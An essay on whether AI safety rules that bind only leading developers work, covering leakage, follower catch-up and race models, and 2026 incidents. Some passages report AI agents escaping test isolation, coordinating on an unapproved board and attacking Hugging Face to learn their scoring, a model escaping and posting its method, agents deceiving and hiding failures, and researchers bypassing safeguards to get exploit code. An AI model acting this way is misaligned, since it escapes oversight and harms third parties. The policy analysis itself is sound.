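If a tax cuts a country's steel emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign steelmakers then emit 15 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 15%, and world emissions fall by 85 tonnes.

Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies of such policies and found typical leakage rates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%, when governments did nothing to offset the cost difference at the border. Most of those studies used economic models to predict leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked at actual trade flows and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market caused leakage in European manufacturing in its early years. Permits were cheap at the time and factories received many of them free, but the measured loss of industry was still much smaller than feared.

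Applying the formula to AI requires counting harm instead of tonnes. For example, a leading developer's safeguards might stop 1,000 people from getting help with cyberattacks. If 300 of them try a model the rule doesn't cover and 200 get help from it, the leakage rate is 20%, and the rule has still kept 800 of the 1,000 from getting help.

The rate can also exceed 100%. Suppose a rule makes a service so inconvenient that 100,000 ordinary users leave it for a foreign one. If one in 1,000 users suffers a serious failure on the original service and three in 1,000 do on the foreign one, the rule prevents 100 failures and causes 300. This happens only if many users move and the foreign service is much more dangerous.

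These numbers are invented, and the real values would have to be measured for AI because the carbon findings can't supply them. Leakage in AI could be faster and larger than carbon leakage. A foreign steelmaker needs ore, energy and spare capacity for every extra tonne, while serving another user with a published model takes only some time on a chip. A developer can also switch to a foreign model by changing a few lines of code, without the distance and transport costs that protect a steelmaker's home market.

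Carbon also does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, and each extra tonne adds a little more. With deliberate misuse, one successful attack can do more harm than thousands of failed ones, so a low leakage rate is less reassuring. A single percentage also doesn't show how leakage changes over time. If no foreign model yet has the dangerous skill, leakage is zero at first and rises when a follower catches up.

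### What customers do when they lose access

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that, in countries that can't train or host frontier models themselves, severe restrictions on AI models are likely to send demand to suppliers outside Western rules and encourage unofficial use. It does not measure either effect.

*Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those elsewhere and found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Google searches for VPNs, which let users appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and then returned to normal. Some developers probably kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, and others still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. The fall in output suggests that many did not immediately find an equally good substitute. But ChatGPT had few strong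 rivals in early 2023, and users who returned to the same American product through a VPN were not moving to a less careful developer.

The American order of June 2026 looks like a better test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the US government directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

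The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem. But if its tests were right, the order could not keep that particular capability from anyone, because Kimi remained available.

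The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The National Law Review notes that the government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt its own AI companies and the economies that relied on them.

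It is not known whether customers left. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models. That figure covers a single period, so it can't show whether the order changed usage. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and Chinese models are cheap. A proper test would need daily usage data by country from before June 12 until well after July 1.

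Even with those figures, the effect would be hard to isolate. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. They also had an obvious alternative from the same company, as AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that Anthropic moved new sessions to Claude Opus 4.8 or to the user's default model. A business might also have stayed with Claude throughout the suspension and then decided to reduce its reliance on American suppliers over the following year, which usage in June would not show.

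The episode supports one part of Siegmann and Anderljung's theory. Anthropic applied the strictest rule to all its users because it could not separate them quickly enough. The rule came from Washington, which Siegmann and Anderljung had thought unlikely to produce this kind of effect.

### What Chinese law requires

How much harm moves abroad depends on how foreign developers behave. China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect, though people often speak of Chinese developers as unregulated. A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, and stop its model from producing prohibited content. If illegal content appears, the company must remove it, correct the model and report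 the matter to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

In a 2024 document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, China's national cybersecurity standards committee told companies to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content.

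These rules deal mainly with political content, discrimination, privacy and social order. Unlike rules in the EU and several American states, the Interim Measures do not require a company to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, or to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The 2024 document urged developers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself, or be misused for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or limit for any of these.

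The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore publish weights for foreign users without meeting the duties that apply to a chatbot in China. The leading Chinese developers run chatbots in China, so their main models go through the domestic process. But the checks on a Chinese service don't apply when someone in Brazil runs the same weights. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and Moonshot removed hacking data, but the companies described these steps as their own decisions.

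The Chinese government can act quickly when it sees its interests at stake. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and used the answers for training. It counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July and more than 12 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. If the allegation is true, some Chinese customers were using an American model without knowing it, which is the reverse of the leakage that Western critics worry about.

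China's internet regulator reportedly summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named. It then sent officials to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices to question executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, which cites The Information. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe* reports that Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 7.4% on the news.

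The Chinese regulator was worried that military, police and corporate secrets might have reached the United States, not that the models were dangerous. But it has direct access to these companies, which the European Commission lacks, and could use it to demand tests of models' hacking or biology capabilities before release if Beijing chose to require them.

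## What followers do when only the leader slows

Followers get some of their progress from leaders, by hiring their staff, imitating their products and training on their models' answers. A leader that slows down therefore gives followers less to learn from. The objection to leader-only rules usually assumes that followers would advance just as fast anyway. Whether a follower would set the pace after the leader slows depends on how fast it could advance without learning from the leader.

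### A leader and a follower in numbers

A short equation describes the follower's position:

follower's speed = own research + d × gap

The gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and *d* measures how quickly the follower learns from the leader. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a leader gains 12 points a year on some scale of capability. The follower gains 3 points a year from its own research and, with *d* at 1.5, another 1.5 points a year for each point it is behind. The gap stops changing when both developers move at the same speed, so 12 = 3 + 1.5 × gap, and the gap is 6 points. The leader covers 6 points in six months, so the follower is six months behind.

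Then a rule halves the leader's speed to 6 points a year. The follower still gains 12 points a year at first, because the gap is still 6 points, but it has less to learn as it gets closer. Eventually it also slows to 6 points a year, half its earlier speed, even though the rule doesn't bind it. It is then 2 points behind the leader, which is now a lag of four months.

The follower sets the pace only when the leader moves more slowly than the follower could on its own, which is 3 points a year. If the leader slows to 2 points a year, the follower overtakes it after about 18 months and continues at 3. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 11 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind, because its progress slows as the gap closes.

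Another follower could look the same from outside. Suppose its own research brings 9 points a year and *d* is 0.5. It too is six months behind a leader that gains 12 points a year, but only a quarter of its progress comes from the leader, compared with three-quarters of the first follower's. The table shows what each follower does when the leader changes speed, and how long each takes to reach a dangerous skill 12 points beyond the leader's present level.

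| Leader's speed (points a year) | Follower with own research of 3 | Follower with own research of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Stays 6 points behind; has the skill in 18 months | Stays 6 points behind; has the skill in 18 months |
| 6 | Settles 2 points behind; 28 months | Overtakes after 17 months; 22 months |
| 2 | Overtakes after 18 months; 54 months | Overtakes after 9 months; 23 months |
| 0 | Overtakes after 11 months; 59 months | Overtakes after 7 months; 23 months |

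Halving the leader's speed delays the dependent follower by ten months and the independent one by less than four. A rule that makes the leader add safeguards without slowing it delays neither follower, so both would still have the skill in 18 months.

Both followers have the same lag to begin with, so the lags that testers measure can't show how a real follower would respond.

### How much followers owe to leaders

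Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a more detailed version of this equation to a leading country and a follower. The follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and as its models begin to help with research. Leaving that growth aside, the follower catches a halted leader after

catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + d × gap / own research)

For the first follower above, this is ln(4)/1.5, or 0.92 years.

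Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up, which implies that it gets about 81% of its progress from the leader at the start. Both inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not findings. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simple formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

Computing power gives a rough check on Gan's model, in which the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer with 1.7% of the leader's computing power could match that speed. China has far more than that. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours estimates about 16 times. If national totals are a fair guide, Chinese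 research would run at 25% to 33% of the American speed. Gan also tried a follower at 27%, which caught up in about nine months, and one at 42%, which took less than eight. On these figures, China might need eight or nine months to catch an American leader that stopped.

A leader that slows without stopping can cut its research deeply and still stay ahead. In Gan's model, the leader normally spends half its computing power on capability research, and it could cut that share to about 0.9% without the follower ever overtaking it. If the follower's research ran at 25% to 33% of the leader's speed, the minimum under the same formula would be between 3% and 6%, which would still be a drastic slowdown. However, a leader this close to the minimum would have almost no lead left, and no time to react if it had underestimated the follower.

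The leader can also gain time by revealing less of its work. In Gan's simulations, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises that to 14.9 months, while slowing its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

When the leader slows, a real follower's government might spend more because it sees a chance to overtake, or less because it no longer fears falling so far behind. Gan's model allows for neither response because it fixes the follower's research programme in advance. This paper and Gan's other paper from the same month, on competition between companies, are both unreviewed preprints. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code for both, and says he checked all of it.

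### Limits on the leader that can add to the danger

Gan also estimates the chance of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, under different limits on the leader. The scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader without rivals gets through this period in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are again the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan estimates that adding a follower that learns about safety half as fast as the leader raises the chance to 80%.

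| Limit on the leader | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Researchers may use only older models to help them | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on the risk in any month | 97% | 99% |

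The last two limits would reduce the risk for a leader without rivals from 75% to 68% and 65%, but in the first column they make the world as a whole more dangerous. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are already very capable. This gives the follower time to build equally capable models while knowing less about how to control them. A 12-month pause near the start does not have this effect, but if the leader spends it only serving customers, the risk is 71% instead of 29%.

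The two columns differ in what happens once one country finishes. In the first, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's, so a leader that finishes later prolongs the danger for everyone. In the second, the follower continues until it also finishes, and the two limits that seemed to backfire are no worse than racing. Gan's warning about domestic limits therefore depends on the winner being able to protect the whole world almost at once.

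Without such protection, the leader's pause achieves little, because the follower still has to go through the most dangerous stage. Slowing the leader until it is barely ahead works better, reducing the risk from 99% to 67%. The follower then also advances more slowly and has more time to learn about safety.

### One careful company among several leaders

A company considering slowing down usually has rivals at its own level, and they may not need to learn anything from it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a basic model of a race between developers in 2016. In the model, each developer decides once how careful to be, and has a reason to take less care because finishing first is valuable.

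How strong that reason is depends on how much time a developer saves by skipping safety work. In the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, a reckless developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability *p*. Developers copy whichever strategy pays better. In a short race, they are all better off being careful if

p > 1 − 1/s

but careful behaviour spreads only if

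p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second condition is harder to meet because a reckless developer racing against a careful one takes the whole prize. If skipping safety makes work 50% faster, the two limits are 33% and 78%. A rule helps only between them, because below 33% it leaves developers worse off and above 78% they are careful anyway. In the main version of the model, the disaster hurts only the developer that causes it, but the pattern also holds when other developers share the loss.

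These formulas also apply to rules that slow developers only slightly. If skipping safety makes a developer only 5% faster, the limits are about 5% and 68%, which leaves a wide range where every developer would prefer that all of them take care, but none does. Even a small advantage is tempting when the winner takes everything, though much less so when rivals can share the market.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one company's restraint would achieve. In the model, three equal companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. When they race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule that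 would serve the three companies best cuts that share to 0.06%, lengthens the time to finish from 18 months to 69, and reduces the risk to 6%.

If one company follows this rule alone, its rivals slow down only a little, from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve, and most of it comes from the company's own models. Gan adds up the danger from the three companies, so making one of them nearly harmless would reduce the risk to about 61% even if the others changed nothing. The rivals' slower pace accounts for the remaining four points. If the danger came entirely from the least careful company, as the objection assumes, one company's restraint would achieve very little.

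Rivals would not necessarily slow down. In Gan's model, they respond to a small restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is small.

Gan set the strength of competition to make racing companies put 50% into research, so the model can't show how strong competition really is. His starting risk of 75% is far above the medians of 5% to 10% that he cites from surveys of AI researchers. When he starts from 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but there is much less risk to remove. The 27% is best read as an example of how little one company might achieve. In the same model, the White House Accord has no effect on the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

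### When rivals would slow down too

In Gan's model, each company chooses one speed for the whole period, so it can't react to what the others do later, whereas real companies can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or stop at any moment. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

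What the firms do depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or may both keep pace with safety research, and either pattern can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace can last and unconditional racing can't.

The term 1 − g is the speed a firm gives up by waiting for safety research. When both firms wait, each loses growth from its own progress but suffers less damage from its rival's, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that waits while its rival races loses the full (1 − g)α.

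In the cooperative pattern, a leader that is level with safety research, or not too far past it, holds back while the follower races to catch up. Then both advance at the speed of safety research. The catching up that critics of leader-only rules fear does no harm here, because only the most advanced model creates danger and the follower has as much to lose from a disaster as the leader. A follower that thought the danger was exaggerated might not stop when it caught up.

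The leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that will never stop earns 1.5% less than if it had raced immediately. If the danger and profits are the same but the rival will stop once it catches up, slowing down is the leader's best choice.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that sees its rival's models only at release can't respond while the rival builds up a lead. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can keep cooperating only if the delay before they see each other's models is short enough. For real leaders, that delay can last months. In a related 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh study races in which a firm that stops can't start again. They examine how quickly firms can monitor each other and what each believes about the other's rationality.

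In Gan's model of competing companies, complete openness is a very different remedy. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead of the others. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models, so the company would have to consider all the danger it was adding, not just its own part. The companies would then slow to the same 0.06% as under the common rule.

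This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and companies that keep some research private have a reason to race again. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the result doesn't cover people using published methods to do harm.

### Anthropic's policy and Amodei's essay

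When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it argued that a careful company pausing alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Gan's model of three companies supports that argument when only one of several leaders stops. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be at the frontier and could continue without its discoveries. The argument is much weaker for the leaders as a group. If a rule slowed all of them, the pace would depend on how fast the followers could advance on their own, and the developers with the weakest protections might slow down too. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone therefore supports binding all the leaders.

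Dario Amodei argued for slowing the whole industry in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Neither company has to slow down to keep that promise. Amodei called the stronger forms of global agreement on speed unlikely.

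Amodei says the size of the American lead limits what democracies can do alone. That limit is probably too strict for a complete halt, since a follower six months behind would need more than six months to catch up. For a slowdown, the length of the lead is the wrong measure, because the result depends on whether the leaders still move faster than the followers' own research. If they do, they could go slowly for years and stay ahead, but if they don't, they could lose the lead within 18 months.

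Nobody knows how fast that research is, and a cautious trial would take time to reveal it. Suppose the leader in the first illustration halves its speed. Six months later, the dependent follower is 3.9 points behind and the independent one 3.3, a difference too small to detect with tests whose estimates for a single model differ by several months. After a year, the dependent follower is 2.9 points behind and the independent one 1.3. The government would then have less than five months before the independent follower took the lead.

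Financial commitments, as well as foreign competition, make it hard for a leader to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that spending is committed for years ahead, and Anthropic is also preparing to list its shares. It would have to keep growing to pay for the computing power even if China were several years behind.

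### Does going faster produce a lasting lead?

Some people want governments to loosen safety rules so that domestic companies stay ahead in the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that this idea depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of hasty deployment.

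As evidence against a lasting lead, he points out that Chinese models caught up quickly even though America had much more computing power and investment. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

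The lead shrank less than these figures suggest. Tests like MMLU have a maximum score, so followers close the gap on them even while leaders pull ahead on harder work. In 2026, testers still found the best open-weight models several months behind, and most of those models were Chinese. Each advantage lasted only months, but the leaders kept finding new ones.

The gap equation shows when Abiri is right. Dividing the settled gap by the leader's speed gives the lag:

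lag = (1/d) × (1 − own research / leader's speed)

For the dependent follower in the illustration, 1/*d* is eight months, so the lag can never be longer than that, however fast the leader goes. Suppose deregulation makes the leader 50% faster, at 18 points a year. The lag grows by only about three weeks, from six months to 6.7, and the follower also speeds up to 18 points a year, so dangerous capabilities reach both countries sooner. But the same increase in speed doubles the leader's lead over the independent follower, from six months to 12.

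Abiri's argument is therefore strongest for followers that learn mostly from the leader, which are also the ones that a slowdown by the leader would hold back. Racing does extend the lead over an independent follower, and slowing down loses it. The claim that China only copies American models is hard to reconcile with the claim that America would lose its lead by slowing down modestly.

Abiri gives good reasons not to abandon safety rules for the sake of speed, but his evidence doesn't show that regulating only the leaders is enough. The faster capabilities spread, the shorter the delay these rules provide.

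Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty, and much of the research he draws on concerns environmental standards. His argument is plausible for duties such as testing and reporting, which cost a large developer little. It does not apply to a pause or a cap on computing power, because those rules are meant to slow developers down.

Abiri accepts that trading safety for speed might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive advantages, such as a breakthrough in defence. Data on chatbots from 2024 can't rule out such advantages in a period when AI does much of the work of improving AI. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the increase in capability takes about three months. A country six months behind would not yet be halfway when the leader finished.

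## Which harms can be reduced and what a delay is worth

Whether a follower that catches up undoes the leader's caution depends on how the developers' efforts combine. Economists have studied how efforts combine in other kinds of shared protection. They traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities, in which the community gets only the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or only the largest (the best shot).

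Suppose each landowner on a low island builds the sea wall in front of their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so building higher than the least careful neighbour gains nothing. Searching for a vaccine is different, because failures elsewhere hardly matter once one laboratory finds a good vaccine. The economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applies these distinctions to international problems. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country to get rid of it, a single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, and the climate responds to total emissions.

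If *x_i* is the care that developer *i* takes, the world's protection *X* under each rule is

weakest link: X = min(x_1, ..., x_n)

best shot: X = max(x_1, ..., x_n)

sum: X = x_1 + ... + x_n

A rule on the leader alone protects everyone while only the leader has the dangerous capability. The objection to leader-only rules assumes the weakest-link formula, in which the least safe developer sets the level of protection, but that formula applies only to developers that already have the capability. Protection falls to a follower's level only once the follower has it too.

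People are also less likely to shirk when the weakest link decides the outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be lowest under that rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. Nobody on the island gains by leaving their own stretch low, because the neighbours can't make up for it. A follower that feared a disaster as much as the leader does would have a similar reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker for misuse, since a company that publishes a model may lose little when a stranger uses it to attack a hospital.

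### Four kinds of harm

| Harm | What the total depends on | What a rule achieves if only leaders obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of the most capable system | The care of the developers at the frontier | Reduces the risk while they stay ahead; followers may add their own later |
| Accidents inside a leading company | That company's care | Reduces the risk whatever followers do |
| Misuse of a widely available capability | The least careful supplier | Delays the harm |
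| Harms that grow with use | The sum over all users | Reduces the harm, unless many users leave |

Loss of control means an AI system pursues something its developer did not intend and people can no longer stop it. If only the most capable system in the world could do this, a leader-only rule would cover the whole danger while the leaders stayed ahead. But the danger may begin at a fixed level of capability, in which case every developer that reaches that level, including followers, adds its own risk.

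Say three leaders each have a 10% chance of losing control, and two less careful followers later have a 20% chance each. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9³ × 0.8² = 53%

A rule that cuts each leader's chance to 1% lowers the total risk to 38%. The followers then account for nearly all the remaining risk, but the rule has removed more than a quarter of the original total. These numbers are invented and don't include any effect the rule might have on the race between developers.

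A leading company can have an accident without any follower being involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

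A rule that bound only OpenAI would have covered the entire source of this harm, though it would not necessarily have prevented it. California's SB 53 already applied to OpenAI, but the law mostly requires a company to publish and follow its own risk framework and does not specify how to seal off a test environment. The break-in is an argument for stricter duties on leading developers, and the existence of less careful followers does not rebut it.

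In another escape, which Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos got out of its test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies of agents built on Chinese models deceiving people, hiding failures or trying to get around restrictions, but no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control on its own. Chinese companies may have less capable agents or may disclose less, but the known escapes happened at companies that leader-only rules bind.

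Rules that bind only the leading developers are least effective against deliberate misuse of a widely available capability. They can only delay it, because an attacker can choose a supplier the rules don't cover.

Harms that grow with use include bad medical advice and emotional dependence on chatbots. Suppose leaders serve 80 of every 100 users and their models cause one unit of harm per user, while followers' models cause two. Total harm is then 80 + 40 = 120. A rule that halves the leaders' rate cuts the total to 80, a third less, even if the followers change nothing. A third of the leaders' users would have to switch to the followers' models to cancel this reduction.

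### The adaptation buffer

The value of a leader-only rule against misuse depends on what people do with the delay. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the delay an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner was answering a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks this can't work indefinitely because any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary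 soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because weapons need enriched uranium.

A temporary delay is easier to defend. Toner supports the existing practice in which new frontier models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. The case for delay also depends on adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm expected from a given spread of a given capability. Restricting a model instead changes how far the capability spreads. A hospital that keeps good backups, for instance, suffers less from ransomware no matter who has the model.

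Delay helps if defenders learn of the capability early and finish their work before it spreads. In symbols, the condition is

W + L ≥ D

where *W* is how long before the leader reaches the capability defenders hear that it is coming, *L* is the lag before it spreads, and *D* is the time their work takes. If defenders learn of the capability only after the leader has it, *W* is negative and they lose part of the lag.

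Governments can therefore gain time by forecasting better as well as by slowing the spread. Recent forecasts of AI's hacking ability have been poor. In November 2025, Britain's AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released in April then went well beyond the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A defender who planned around the first estimate would have started too late.

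### A software flaw and a six-month lag

To remove a flaw from software, somebody has to find it, the software's maker has to fix it, and users have to install the fix. Finding flaws is a best-shot task, because one good model is enough. Installing fixes is closer to a sum, because each organization that updates is safer and adds to overall safety. Within a company's network, installing fixes can become a weakest-link problem, because an attacker may need only one machine without the fix.

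Suppose a leader gives defenders a new model on day 0, and they find a serious flaw by day 30. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows a maker 90 days to fix one, so say the fix comes out on day 120. Assume the number of unprotected machines then halves every 30 days. The table shows how many machines are still unprotected when an equally capable open-weight model is released.

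| Lag | Machines still unprotected |
|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | 100% |
| 5 months (150 days) | 50% |
| 6 months (180 days) | 25% |
| 8 months (240 days) | 6% |

Only the 90 days comes from actual practice, and many makers work faster, but the pattern would be similar with other numbers. The first four months of lag protect no machines, and the next two protect three-quarters of them. A two-month difference in the lag can therefore determine whether the delay was useful, and testers disagree by more than that about a single model. Faster repairs help as much as a longer lag. If the maker needed 30 days instead of 90, a four-month lag would leave 25% of machines unprotected, the same share as a six-month lag with 90-day repairs.

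The table leaves out the danger that a fix to open-source software can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks this way. A fix that comes out after a capable open-weight model has arrived may therefore briefly put users at greater risk. People who update slowly are better off if the fix comes out while only trusted defenders have such a model.

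With an AI model, attackers can turn publicly known flaws into a working attack within hours. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a researcher's time. A company that takes a month to install updates is exposed to such attacks for most of that month.

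Programmers also keep writing code with new flaws, so defenders have to keep looking for them. As long as a lag persists, defenders can search each new version of a program with a better model than attackers have. Toner thinks this works in some cases but shouldn't be the whole strategy, since many useful defences, such as planning how to recover from a major attack, don't require the best model.

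### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer in 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model.

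The model was a real advance in hacking ability. In AISI's tests that April, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

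Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A discovery helps users only after the software's maker has fixed the flaw and the fix has reached their machines, so the number of installed fixes would be a much better measure of what the head start achieved. Finding many flaws at once can also make repair the bottleneck, especially for open-source projects that a few volunteers maintain.

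The head start was short. Shortly before GLM-5.3 came out, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said of Mythos's ability to produce working attacks that "Nothing open-weight is close to that," according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The article also reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, which would be 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the example above, a lag that long would leave about 59% of machines unprotected.

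GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview on one test, the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. When Anthropic ran both models on it, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic has reasons to stress the threat, but gains nothing from making its own model look easy to match.

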